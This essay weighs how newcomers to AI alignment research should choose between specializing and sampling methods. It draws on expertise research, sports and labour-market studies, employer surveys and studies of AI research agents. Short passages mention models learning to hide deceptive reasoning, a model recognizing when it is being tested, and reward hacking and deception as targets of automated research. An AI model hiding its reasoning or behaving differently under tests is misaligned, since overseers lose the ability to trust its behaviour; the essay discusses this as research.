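**Debugging** is the closest to chess. When a training run becomes unstable, an engineer can reduce the size of each training step, restart, and soon see whether the problem has gone. The same faults recur in different projects, so someone who has fixed a hundred unstable runs has probably learned real cues. Their intuition is less reliable for faults that don't cause an error. A batch of wrongly labelled data might only lower a model's accuracy slightly, and an engineer who never finds it can't learn from it.

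Improving a proxy metric also gives quick, exact feedback, which is why it can be so misleading. For example, each drop in an SAE's reconstruction error would have felt like progress in understanding models, whether or not it was.

Sometimes the researcher's own work distorts the evidence, as the physician's did. If developers penalize signs of deception in a model's written reasoning, the signs may disappear only because the model has learned to hide them. Developers who mistook this for honesty would trust the method more with each model they used it on, even though it doesn't work.

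**Judging whether a method will hold for much more capable systems** puts a researcher in the same position as the manager who never saw low scorers, because no one has seen the cases that matter, however long they have worked in the field. Making predictions about the next model provides some practice. A researcher who could check two such predictions a year would have 20 cases after ten years, spread over methods that keep changing. Chess masters, by comparison, learn to recognize an estimated 50,000 to 100,000 patterns.

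Extrapolation can work when change follows a regular pattern. If a probe's accuracy has risen steadily across ten model sizes, a researcher has some reason to expect it to rise again in a slightly larger model. But a new ability can break the pattern. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, a researcher could have mistaken the model's growing ability to recognize tests for an improvement in safety.

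Long practice can therefore give researchers trustworthy intuition about training runs, but it may make them more confident in their forecasts about much more capable systems without making those forecasts more accurate. Colleagues who have seen a researcher fix bugs quickly may trust that researcher's forecasts too readily.

This limit applies to a researcher's intuition. They may still have good theoretical reasons to expect a method to fail, and others can check those reasons step by step. On such questions, a senior researcher's reasons deserve more weight than their years of experience.

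Replacing intuition with a fixed rule helps in some fields where cues are weak. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared experts' judgements with simple formulas or other mechanical methods. The mechanical methods did better in 63 studies, about as well in 65, and worse in eight. But building a formula requires many similar cases with known outcomes, which nobody has for AI much more capable than today's.

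Knowing the history of several methods may help more. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, a review of the forecasting tournaments, reports that short online training made forecasters 6 to 11 per cent more accurate each year. The training included considering several reference classes, or groups of similar past cases. An SAE specialist could ask how many promising interpretability methods still worked on models released two years later, instead of considering only SAEs. They could learn that history by reading, without having worked on the other methods.

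### Can short projects and mentors build research taste?

Many researchers think that research judgement can be learned despite slow feedback. They often call it research taste, meaning a sense of which problems are worth working on and which results to pursue or distrust. Neel Nanda made this case in essays published in 2025. He accepts that feedback on the choice of a problem can take months, while feedback on code takes minutes. He therefore advises newcomers to start with projects lasting a few days and to get faster feedback from mentors, for instance by predicting a mentor's answer before asking for it.

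Research on learning environments supports part of this advice. Hogarth and colleagues recommend deliberately making learning environments kind. In earlier experiments, two of these researchers had people watch many runs of a random process, and the participants then gave quite accurate answers to probability questions that people usually get wrong. Alignment researchers do something similar when they hide a goal in a model for colleagues to find, or make artificial data whose true structure they know.

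Short projects also seem to teach people when to distrust a result. Kantamneni and colleagues, for example, learned in a single project how important strong baselines are.

Mentors are a less certain source of feedback, because a student who predicts a mentor's answer correctly has learned what the mentor thinks, which may be wrong. Kahneman and Klein accept peers' opinions as a measure of expertise only if there is evidence that those opinions reflect actual performance. In 2023 and 2024, a student with a good sense of what interpretability mentors liked would probably have chosen to work on sparse autoencoders. DeepMind's researchers changed their minds about the method after testing it on a practical task, which gave them feedback that a mentor's approval could not have.

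Projects lasting a few days also give little practice in judging questions that take years to answer. And most people who write about acquiring research taste have had successful careers. Others may have completed just as many short projects under equally good mentors without developing taste, but they rarely publish guides.

Researchers could check their own progress by writing down a probability before each experiment and scoring it afterwards. The tournament used the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is

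score = (p_yes − o_yes)² + (p_no − o_no)²

Here each p is the probability given to an answer, and each o is 1 if that answer was correct and 0 if it wasn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an 80 per cent chance that a linear probe will beat an SAE scores 0.08 if it does and 1.28 if it doesn't, while someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.5. A researcher who predicted the result of one experiment a week would have 25 scored predictions in about six months. Mellers and colleagues separated the best forecasters from the worst with the same number of closed questions. The researcher's score, though, would measure judgement only about experiments that finish within a week.

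## Is it better to specialize early or to sample first?

A newcomer can use short projects to try several methods before choosing one, which is usually called sampling, or spend that time getting good at a single method. Psychologists have argued about this trade-off for decades, mostly using evidence about young musicians, athletes and chess players. Economists have studied a version of it among university students.

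### The case for an early start

The best-known argument for starting early comes from *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance* (Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer, 1993). The paper argues that differences in performance, even among elite performers, closely follow how much deliberate practice people have done. Deliberate practice is effortful activity designed to improve performance, such as repeating a difficult passage until it is right. The best violin students in the study had averaged about 10,000 hours of it by age 20. Malcolm Gladwell's *Outliers* popularized this figure as the "10,000-hour rule", although the psychologist Brooke Macnamara points out in Scientific American's *Here's how much practice you need to become the best* that these students were not world-class performers.

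If hours of practice matter most, a late starter will struggle to catch up, because nobody can sustain effortful practice all day. Suppose two researchers each practice 1,000 hours a year and one starts three years before the other. At the end of the later starter's first year, they have 4,000 and 1,000 hours, and nine years after that they have 13,000 and 10,000. The head start therefore makes the most difference in the first few years, which are the ones that matter to someone who expects very capable AI soon.

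Hours of practice predict performance much better in some fields than in others. Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2014), in *Deliberate practice and performance in music, games, sports, education, and professions*, combined 157 results from more than 11,000 people. Practice accounted for 26 per cent of the variance in performance (a measure of how much people differ) in games, 21 per cent in music, 18 per cent in sports, 4 per cent in education and less than 1 per cent in professions. Across all five fields, it accounted for about 12 per cent, according to Princeton University's *Becoming an expert takes more than practice* (2014).

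The figure for professions does not mean that professionals learn nothing from practice, since most of them have already trained for years and good work is harder to score than a chess game. Macnamara (2016) accepts in *The relationship between deliberate practice and performance in sports* that unreliable measurements presumably account for some of the unexplained variance. Many professions are also wicked learning environments, where practice may not teach the right lessons.

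Defenders of deliberate practice say that the meta-analyses counted the wrong activities. Debatin, Hopp and colleagues (2021) argue that practice has to be tailored to the individual, and that many of the studies in the meta-analyses never measured whether it was. In their study of 178 chess players, the link between practice and performance depended substantially on how good and how individualized the practice was. But a theory is hard to test if its supporters can dismiss weak results by saying the studies measured the wrong kind of practice, and Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald (2020) question whether the theory is testable in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*

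*Not All Practice Is Created Equal*, a 2026 study of 44,213 Chess.com players, avoids some of this dispute because it used the site's own records of what people did. Activities close to deliberate practice were associated with 3.61 times as much improvement per hour as playing games, but the players spent more than 90 per cent of their time on games. They chose their own activities, so those who practised may also have been keener to improve. Still, the result is a reason not to equate years spent on a method with skill in it. A researcher who has trained SAEs with the same settings for two years may have had little practice in Ericsson's sense.

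### Late developers at the top

In *Range* (2019), the journalist David Epstein made the popular case against early specialization. He contrasts Tiger Woods, who started golf as a toddler, with Roger Federer, who played many sports before concentrating on tennis. Two examples can show only that both routes exist. To find out which is more common, Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025) reviewed 19 datasets covering 34,839 adult top performers in *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*.

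The best young athletes had started their main sport earlier than weaker athletes of the same age, practised it more, played other sports less and improved faster. Among adults, however, world-class athletes had started their main sport later than national-class athletes, practised it less, played other sports more and improved more slowly at first. On average, the world-class athletes had spent nine years of childhood and adolescence playing two other sports.

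The review found similar patterns outside sport, though in much smaller groups for some fields.

| Field | Who was compared | How the higher group or the more successful works differed |
|---|---|---|
| Sport | 812 world-class and 1,496 national-class athletes | Later start, less practice in the main sport, more in others |
| Physics and chemistry | 330 Nobel laureates and 1,595 nominees who did not win | Lower citation ranking early in their careers |
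| German science | 45 Nobel laureates and 307 winners of the top national award | Later first professorship, more study and work in other fields |
| Chess | 15 players ranked in the world's top three and 9 ranked fourth to tenth | 62 rating points lower at 14, 48 points higher at their peak |
| Opera | 911 operas by 59 composers | More earlier works across all genres, fewer in the same genre |

These differences are moderate. In sport, the gap in practice outside the main discipline was 0.51 standard deviations. If the amounts follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen world-class athlete would have done more of this practice than a randomly chosen national-class athlete about 64 per cent of the time. The gap was 0.58 in science and 0.39 in music.

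What counts as breadth also varies by field. For scientists, it includes other professions, music, art and crafts as well as other sciences. A physicist who paints is gaining a different kind of breadth from an SAE researcher who spends six months on RLHF.

The review's most quoted finding is that top young performers and top adults are nearly 90 per cent different people. In sport, 18 per cent of athletes who competed internationally as juniors later did so as adults, and 28 per cent of adult internationals had done so as juniors. Güllich and colleagues combine the two figures into the share of people in either group who belonged to both:

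overlap = 1 / (1/0.18 + 1/0.28 − 1) ≈ 0.12

About 88 per cent of the athletes were either international juniors or adult internationals, but not both. This figure understates how well early success predicts adult success. Fewer than 1 per cent of young athletes reach international junior championships, but they make up 28 per cent of adult internationals. The review reports that the odds of competing internationally as an adult were about 49 times as high for international juniors as for everyone else.

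The reversal also appears only near the top. Among adults below the elite level, more practice in the main discipline still went with better performance, while practice in other disciplines made a negligible difference. Someone who wants to become a capable alignment researcher is closer to these adults than to a Nobel laureate. The results at the very top would matter more to someone who thinks a handful of exceptional people will do most of the valuable alignment work.

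### Can selection explain the reversal?

Critics, including Michel Nivard in a 2025 preprint, argue that the negative relationship between early and adult performance comes from studying only people who succeeded. Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias* (2025), a Danish blog post, quotes Nivard as calling the pattern "the mechanical consequence of selection".

Invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose that 1,000 out of 100,000 young athletes are early stars.

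| | Become world-class | Become national-class | Chance of becoming world-class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 early stars | 40 | 160 | 4% |
| 99,000 others | 60 | 140 | 0.06% |

A researcher who studied only the 400 successful adults would find that 20 per cent of the early stars were world-class, compared with 30 per cent of the others. Early success would look like a disadvantage, even though early stars were about 66 times as likely as other young athletes to reach world class.

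Selection can also make breadth look helpful when it isn't. In *Jumping to Conclusions*, Downey uses the example of height and jumping ability, which he says are unrelated in the general population. Among competitive volleyball players, the shorter ones tend to be better jumpers, because short people who can't jump rarely make the team. Similarly, an athlete who reached national level despite spending years on other sports probably had some other advantage, such as unusual talent. That advantage could carry them to world class, and the other sports would appear to be the cause. Edson Filho, a sport psychology researcher at Boston University, told Scientific American that the review doesn't address money and coaching, which could be advantages of this kind.

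Güllich and colleagues considered two statistical explanations, the narrow range of performance among elites and the tendency of extreme scores to be followed by more ordinary ones. They rejected both because neither fits a relationship that turns negative. But this doesn't answer Nivard, since selection on success can turn a positive relationship negative. The preprint *Studying the Best Can Mislead* reports such reversals in simulations and in long-term data from chess and athletics, and finds that the results depend strongly on how narrowly researchers define "elite".

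*From youth basketball to the NBA*, a study by Güllich and other researchers, reduces the problem by starting with teenagers. The researchers surveyed 627 top-ranked American high school players in 2018 and 2019. Forty of them had signed an NBA contract by the age of 22, and the researchers matched each with a player of similar age, position and national ranking who had not. Before age 14, 36 of the 40 future NBA players (90 per cent) had taken part in other organized sports, compared with 21 of the 40 others (52.5 per cent).

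Matching by ranking doesn't fully remove selection effects, since a teenager who reached the same ranking with less basketball may be more talented. McCormick, in *Disproving the Science around Specialization*, adds that people have used the study to recommend playing several sports in high school, even though the difference it found was at younger ages. That objection is even stronger against using the study to advise a 25-year-old with a mathematics degree.

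Sampling may still be useful despite this criticism, but comparisons among elites can't establish its benefits. Rutgers' *What Happens to Early Youth Sport Stars?* (2026) takes this position, accepting that many adult champions developed late but warning parents not to conclude that early success or specialization does harm.

### Choosing a subject in England and Scotland

University students are closer in age to people entering alignment research, and the difference between English and Scottish degrees makes it possible to compare early and later specialization without selecting only people who succeeded. English students traditionally apply to study one subject and focus on it from the start, while Scottish students usually take several subjects for their first two years before specializing.

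In *Discovering One's Talent* (2011), the economist Ofer Malamud used this difference and a survey of 1980 graduates to study how often people enter an occupation unrelated to their degree. If university mainly teaches field-specific skills, English graduates should leave their field less often, because they have spent longer on it and would lose more by leaving. If university also helps students find out what suits them, Scottish graduates should leave less often, because they knew more when they chose their field.

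Malamud found that English graduates were more likely than Scottish graduates to leave their field. He concluded that the benefit of a better match outweighed the extra skills that early specializers gave up by switching. But England and Scotland also had different schools and job markets, which could account for some of the difference. And leaving a field isn't always a mistake, since people may move to take a better job.

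In a companion paper, Malamud found that graduates who switched to unrelated occupations earned less at first, but their wages grew faster and caught up after several years. A poor first choice is therefore a fairly small setback over a forty-year career, but a larger one for someone who thinks that only the next five years matter.

These results support what Güllich and colleagues call the search-and-match hypothesis, that people who try several disciplines are more likely to find one that suits them. The review also suggests that breadth might help by making people better at learning, or by protecting them from burnout or from getting stuck in a discipline they no longer enjoy. Malamud's study does not directly test either explanation.

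### Exploration followed by focus

Finding a good match is only useful if the person then commits to it. Lu Liu and colleagues studied this in 2021 by looking at what people did before and during a "hot streak", a run of high-impact work. According to Güllich and colleagues, the sample included 20,040 scientists, 4,377 film directors and 2,016 artists, all with careers of at least ten years.

People tended to work on a wider range of topics or styles before a hot streak, then narrow their work once it began. Neither exploration nor focus alone was associated with a hot streak, but exploration followed by focus was. This suggests that a researcher who keeps sampling and never settles would be less likely to have one, as would a researcher who focuses on a single topic without exploring first.

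The review describes the exploration as work in "other disciplines", but Liu's team measured the scientists' exploration by the variety of their research topics, which can all lie within one discipline. That makes the study more relevant to a choice between alignment methods. An interpretability researcher who tries SAEs, linear probes and steering before concentrating on one of them would fit the pattern.

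Success may cause the focus, though. A scientist who tries five topics and finds a promising result in one will probably spend the next few years on it, while one who finds nothing has no reason to settle. Exploration followed by focus could then simply describe exploration that worked, and focusing on an unpromising topic would not produce the same benefit.

Exploring before focusing also seems to conflict with Mannucci and Yong's finding that depth helped Hollywood animators early in their careers and breadth helped them later. Both can be true because a hot streak may come at any stage of a career. The scientists in Liu's sample had each published at least 20 papers, and many may have explored new topics long after learning their first one thoroughly. So Liu's study supports exploring before a major commitment more than it supports postponing all depth early in a career.

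### Sampling when time is short

Many people in alignment research believe AI systems will soon become far more capable than humans. If they are right, a researcher has fewer years to benefit from choosing a better method, but trying the alternatives still takes just as long.

A simple model with invented numbers shows the tradeoff. A researcher is choosing between two methods, each with an independent, even chance of suiting them. They produce three units of useful work a year with a method that suits them and one with a method that doesn't. Choosing blindly gives an average of two units a year. If they sample both first, they produce nothing while sampling but then average 2.5 units a year, because there is a 75 per cent chance that at least one method suits them.

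| Strategy | 2 years left | 5 years left | 10 years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose blindly and never switch | 4.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| Sample for a year, then choose | 2.5 | 10.0 | 22.5 |
| Sample for three months, then choose | 4.4 | 11.9 | 24.4 |
| Choose blindly, switch after a year if it doesn't suit | 4.5 | 12.0 | 24.5 |

A year of sampling is not worthwhile with two years left, makes no net difference with five, and is worthwhile with ten. Three months of sampling is worthwhile even with two years left, if that is long enough to judge. It may be long enough to find out whether someone enjoys the daily work, but probably not whether they will have good ideas.

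The main argument against rushing to specialize is the risk of a poor match. In the model, someone with two years left who picks an unsuitable method and stays with it produces two units, while someone who picks well produces six. A short horizon leaves less time both to avoid this mistake and to correct it.

The last row suggests that starting real work on one method can be as good a test as sampling, because the researcher produces something while finding out whether the method suits them. This depends on the researcher being free to switch. The model has no penalty for switching, but the first papers after a move tend to have less impact, and even a small penalty would make three months of sampling the better choice. A doctoral student whose funding is tied to one method may not be able to switch at all, so sampling before committing is more useful to them than to someone on a six-month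 grant.

Someone who thinks the deadline is equally likely to be two or ten years away would average 12.5 units by sampling for a year and 12 by choosing blindly and never switching. The ten-year case affects the average more because it contains more work. But if work done in the two-year case were twice as valuable, perhaps because few other people would have time to help, choosing blindly would do slightly better.

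People entering alignment research have also already done some sampling. A physics graduate who has worked as a programmer knows something about whether they prefer proofs, experiments or building tools, and doesn't need nine years in other disciplines to find out. Starting late is also less of a disadvantage than in violin or chess, because the field is young. For example, someone who chose to work on sparse autoencoders in 2024 wasn't competing with people who had used them on large language models for a decade.

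Researchers who sample methods learn how well each one suits them, but much less about how long it will last. Someone who tried SAEs and linear probes for three months each in 2024 could have correctly concluded that they were better at SAEs and specialized in them, even though SAEs became less well regarded the following year.

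## What do alignment employers and training programmes ask for?

A research method that suits someone may do little to help them get a job. Much of the evidence on what alignment employers want comes from MATS, a training programme in which newcomers spend ten weeks on research with an experienced mentor.

### Connectors, iterators and amplifiers

In the winter and spring of 2024, yams, Jones and colleagues ("yams" is a forum username) interviewed 31 researchers, heads of organizations, funders and policy experts for a MATS report, *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*. They sorted researchers into three types:

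- **Connectors** link theory with experiments. They choose what to test on the basis of their own account of the problem. One example is Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2017 paper on human preferences.
- **Iterators** run many experiments quickly and learn from each result. Neel Nanda is an example.
- **Amplifiers** know enough to be useful as researchers, but are best at communicating and at managing people and projects.

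These types don't correspond to specialists and generalists. Connectors tend to stay with a single agenda, while Iterators may contribute to a wide range of projects. Iterators still need depth, mostly in running machine learning experiments and writing code. Even people with technical skills may need six months or more of further training before they are useful to an AI safety team.

The table shows which types each kind of employer or funder wanted most.

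| Employer or funder | First priority | Second priority |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at the largest AI developers | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical organizations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine learning engineers |
| Technical organizations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Funders of independent researchers | Iterators | Connectors |

The large developers had a backlog of experiments and wanted people who could work through it. Small organizations usually form around one Connector's idea, so they need people to test that idea more than they need someone with a new one. Their founders can manage a handful of staff themselves, but organizations seemed to have a strong need for Amplifiers as they approached 20 staff. Funders wanted more proposals on a few established research directions and fewer speculative new agendas.

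Few organizations wanted to hire a Connector, though most would have made an exception for an experienced one with a record of influential ideas. But many aspiring Connectors were applying to MATS and similar programmes. New Connectors can take years to produce useful work, because they have to learn several theories of the alignment problem and test their own against other people's. An inexperienced Iterator can help a team much sooner.

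yams and colleagues suggest that employers can recognize Iterators by their output. If two postdoctoral researchers have spent equally long in academia and their papers are of similar quality, the one with more papers is the better Iterator. This rule could discourage breadth, because the machine learning researchers in Bao and Li's study published more when they stayed close to their earlier work. An employer who counts papers would therefore tend to favour people who had not changed direction.

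### What employers wanted by late 2025

MATS Research interviewed another 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. Technical organizations still strongly preferred Iterators, but most expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI systems took over more of the routine experimental work. The newer report describes Connectors as people who create entirely new research paradigms, a narrower group than yams and colleagues had in mind. This change in definition could explain some of the apparent change in demand.

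The newer report's author told a reader that MATS had not formally checked how well the 2024 findings had held up. His impression was that the three types were still useful, but laboratories now wanted a mixture of Connector and Iterator, or at least Iterators with "extreme research taste". This is a forecast about hiring, and the people interviewed in 2024 had disagreed with one another about future needs.

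The skills that technical employers found lacking in 2025 were mostly general. They wanted people with deeper training in machine learning who could navigate a large existing codebase, coordinate with other teams and choose promising research questions without constant guidance. None of these skills is an alignment method such as RLHF or sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Language model evaluation is the only specialism that MATS Research says could help an outside candidate get a research job at a large developer.

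The interviews give newcomers little reason to think that knowing one method very well would make up for weak programming or poor judgement about what to test. But the interviews asked general questions about the field's needs, which tend to produce general answers, so employers may still care about method. A team hiring for interpretability would probably prefer someone who had done interpretability.

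Employers also relied heavily on personal references. Experienced researchers have limited time to supervise, so organizations wanted recruits who could work almost independently. MATS Research reports that the best evidence of this was having worked with the person, or hearing about them from a trusted colleague who had, and that this counted for more than credentials, interviews or even publications. It also concludes that fellowships play a crucial role in hiring. MATS runs such a fellowship and so has an interest in that conclusion, but it acknowledges that three months is often too short to tell who can work independently.

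A newcomer who samples several methods for a few months each may therefore end up with weaker references, a drawback that the earlier comparison of sampling strategies left out. Four mentors who each saw a beginner for three months may be less convincing referees than one who watched them improve for a year. Working on several methods under one mentor would avoid much of this problem.

### Are non-research generalists the scarcest group?

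Some people in the field think it now needs managers and organizers more than researchers. About 18 months after the 2024 report, its co-author Ryan Kidd told the podcast Into AI Safety that Amplifiers were the "low hanging fruit" for people trying to build the field. Topaz and colleagues (2026) go further in *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers. It's generalists*, where "generalists" means non-research generalists, including founders.

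Topaz and colleagues count around 20 research fellowships, which they expect to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, and about seven programmes for other kinds of work, with around 300 places. That is seven or eight research trainees for every trainee in other work. But they estimate that a few thousand people do AI safety research and a few hundred do other work, a ratio of very roughly ten to one, so non-research work has at least its share of trainees compared with the existing workforce. Most of the seven programmes, however, prepare people for journalism, policy, communications or founding organizations. Topaz and colleagues estimate that the routes into "fieldbuilding", which includes running courses and fellowships, lead to only five to ten hires a year.

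Their evidence from job applications is more direct. They say that research vacancies attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other vacancies often attract no more than five, despite hundreds of applications. For these other roles, a qualified applicant must be generally competent, strongly committed to the mission and already familiar with AI safety. They don't list equivalent requirements for researchers, so the two counts may reflect different standards. They draw on their own hiring and on anecdotes from unnamed organizations.

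The post, written for Kairos and Constellation, announces a three-month residency for 15 to 30 non-research generalists. Both organisations have a good view of the problem from running such programmes, but they also benefit if others believe in it. The post explicitly claims only that such staff are harder to find than researchers, not that they do more good.

Another group studied the same question using eight interview responses from at most seven people, and found that the shortage was uneven. One interviewee, who matches candidates with employers, said that about half of the roles they handled in a year were close to operations. The head of a small, established research organization said that hiring such staff was not one of its main problems, because a referral had recently filled its vacancy. Most interviewees worked in governance or field-building, so the study provides little evidence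 about technical laboratories. Enisa Ismaili, who answered readers' comments on the study, is also developing a project to close the gap.

Readers raised several objections. One doubted some interviewees' claim that an experienced manager from another industry could learn enough about AI safety in a few weeks. Another complained that "generalist" lumps together specialized jobs, and suggested looking at what organizations spend on these roles instead of asking them what is difficult. In later interviews by the same group, one employer reported regularly finding at least 20 apparently qualified candidates in a hiring round, which is hard to reconcile with a limit of five.

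For someone choosing between alignment methods, this dispute matters mainly if they would also enjoy managing research.

### How employers read a mixed record

Part of the apparent shortage may come from employers failing to recognize suitable people. In a forum comment, Khvostov distinguishes generalists from "legible generalists", whose records employers know how to interpret. Employers could also overlook researchers whose CVs list several methods. Two studies of other labour markets reach opposite conclusions about whether a focused record helps.

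*Robust Identities or Non-Entities?* (Zuckerman, Kim and colleagues, 2002) studied film actors using interviews and career data from the Internet Movie Database. Casting directors see far more applicants than they can assess, so they first discard anyone who doesn't clearly fit the part. A new actor with a record in one genre passes this stage more easily than one who has tried several, because a varied record could mean the actor has many talents or none. Actors who become known for one type of role therefore find it easier to get more of that work, but harder to get other types of role. The advantage shrinks once an actor is established and nobody doubts that they can act.

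Specialists' advantage in getting work declined with experience. Zuckerman and colleagues take this as evidence that employers partly use focus as a substitute for information about ability, since the advantage should have grown if it came simply from learning more about the genre. They expect the effect only where ability is hard to judge, credentials are not very informative, and the boundaries between categories matter but people can still cross them. Academic employers also sort people by category. Of 46 vacancies for sociologists advertised in December 2000, 41 specified an area of research.

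In *The Specialist Discount*, Merluzzi and Phillips (2016) studied graduates of a leading American business school. They found that those who had concentrated on investment banking before and during their degree were less likely to receive several job offers, and received smaller starting bonuses, than similar graduates with less focused records. The figures below come from their 2014 draft, which covered 378 graduates from 2008 and 2009. They later changed how they measured focus.

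| Estimate for graduates who entered investment banking | Focused record | Less focused record |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of receiving more than one offer | 8% | 21% |
| Starting bonus, 2008 | $70,560 | $95,824 |
| Starting bonus, 2009 | $67,017 | $91,013 |

The bonuses are the model's predictions for two hypothetical graduates who differ only in focus. In the draft, graduates counted as focused only if they had worked in finance, studied it, joined the banking club, taken a banking internship and then accepted a banking job. Sixty per cent of those who went into banking met all five conditions.

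Merluzzi and Phillips expect employers to value focus less when employers have already screened candidates thoroughly, candidates have chosen the experiences on their records, and there are many specialists for each vacancy. The banks already knew these graduates were able, and focused candidates were so common that they were easy to replace. Merluzzi says in Tulane University's *It pays to be well rounded* (2015) that focus can help when employers know little about a candidate's ability or when specialists are rare.

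A newcomer to alignment without a well-known mentor is more like the new actor. An employer with hundreds of applications and little time to supervise can't easily tell whether a candidate's four short projects on four methods show versatility or an inability to finish anything. Laboratories have better information than a casting director because they can test programming directly, but a programming test doesn't measure research judgement.

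Someone with a strong reference from a mentor the employer trusts is closer to the business graduate. If they work on a crowded topic, as SAE researchers did in 2024, a second method could distinguish them from dozens of similar applicants. The comparison is weaker for jobs that need rare or complex knowledge, as many research jobs do, because Merluzzi and Phillips still expect employers to reward focus there. Everyone in their analysis had received at least one offer, so the study shows how breadth affected the choice and pay of people who could already get a job. It provides no evidence that breadth helps anyone get their first job.

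A focused record can include several methods. In Zuckerman and colleagues' account, employers' categories reflect their beliefs about which skills go together. A researcher with papers on SAEs, linear probes and steering would look focused to an employer who thinks of all three as interpretability. Adding a paper on agent foundations might make the record look scattered, unless the applicant can explain how it relates to the others.

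## Does depth keep its value when AI systems do much of the research?

By late 2025, most technical employers in AI safety expected AI systems to take over more of the routine experimental work. Researchers have since tested how much of the research AI agents can do by having them plan projects, write the code, run experiments and decide what to try next. The agents did well when they had a score to improve but badly when they had an open question to answer.

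### Agents with a score to improve

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built automated alignment researchers from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each team of five agents tried to reduce one of ten known failures in a small open model. The failures included deception, reward hacking, compliance with jailbreaks, and sycophancy, here meaning giving in to a user's mistaken belief. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, saw the score, and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

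Three to five benchmarks (standard tests) measured each failure. On each one, a method's score was

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A method that raised a model's score from 0.6 to 0.7, where 1 is perfect, closed a quarter of the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if there is even one benchmark on which a method makes no progress. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

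For comparison, 28 researchers had up to eight hours each to develop an idea. They averaged 2.5 years in AI safety, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the agents could revise their ideas after seeing results and the people could not. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 noisy scores, so part of it is luck. If 150 methods were equally good and random error had a standard deviation of three points, the best would score about eight points above average by chance.

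The team also started 30 new runs from the human ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. Both sets reached similar scores, so starting from an experienced researcher's idea gave no measurable benefit. But every agent had read the same survey of human research, and the agents relied on it heavily. For power seeking, 95 per cent of their methods used preference training, mostly direct preference optimization.

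People also chose the failures and the benchmarks. The choice of benchmarks mattered because agents that worked on only one did not find a fix that generalized. An earlier version of the paper had a broader title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The new title limits the claim to failures that researchers already understand well enough to measure.

### How much AI does at Anthropic

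In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leads" means the AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90 per cent of the work involved AI at least as a collaborator, and Claude did none of it fully autonomously.

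Anthropic reported these figures about itself, and its own models rated the work using Slack messages and other internal records. The company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-produced work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

The 26 per cent also covers AI development in general, not just alignment research. In a sample week in July, safety work used about 6 per cent of the computing power for all AI research, but about 12 per cent of the computing power for AI-driven research. Safety researchers at Anthropic therefore seem to use agents at least as heavily as their colleagues, although computing power is a rough measure of research.

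METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that by October 2026 the company was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times, and reports that METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty. Staff mostly used AI as an assistant. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this.

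In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these estimates very little weight because people had put little effort into their answers, and because speeding up a researcher's own tasks 12 times does not speed up the whole company as much.

### Agents with an open question

Alignment researchers often have no score to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the main questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them, and the other was about how a model for tabular data could detect data unlike what it was built for. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus computing power for experiments.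 Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers.

The agents did almost all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and people had to fix only one software bug. But the reviewers gave the papers scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents started with hypotheses much like the authors', then dropped them after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. AI reviewers raised many of the criticisms the human experts later made, but mixed them with minor complaints, and the agents gave both similar weight. When a review questioned the basic design, the agents added caveats instead of changing the experiments.

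Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways, and Kirgis and colleagues plan further tests with newer models. The collaborators' expectations show how hard progress is to predict. Before the experiment, nine of the 11 thought the agents would get stuck on errors they could not fix.

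### Cheaper methods or scarcer judgement?

The case for breadth is that an AI assistant can explain an unfamiliar method, write the code and suggest sensible settings. An SAE specialist who would once have needed months to learn RLHF might get a first result in days, and so give up less depth to gain a second method. If so, newcomers to a method should gain more from AI help than experts do. Researchers who use AI should also face a smaller pivot penalty, though nobody seems to have tested this.

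The case for depth also starts from AI making experiments easier to run. If almost anyone can run an experiment, noticing that a plausible result is wrong becomes the scarce skill. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated research could produce a convincing safety assessment containing errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. This could happen even if no AI is trying to sabotage the work, because many alignment tasks have no clear test of success.

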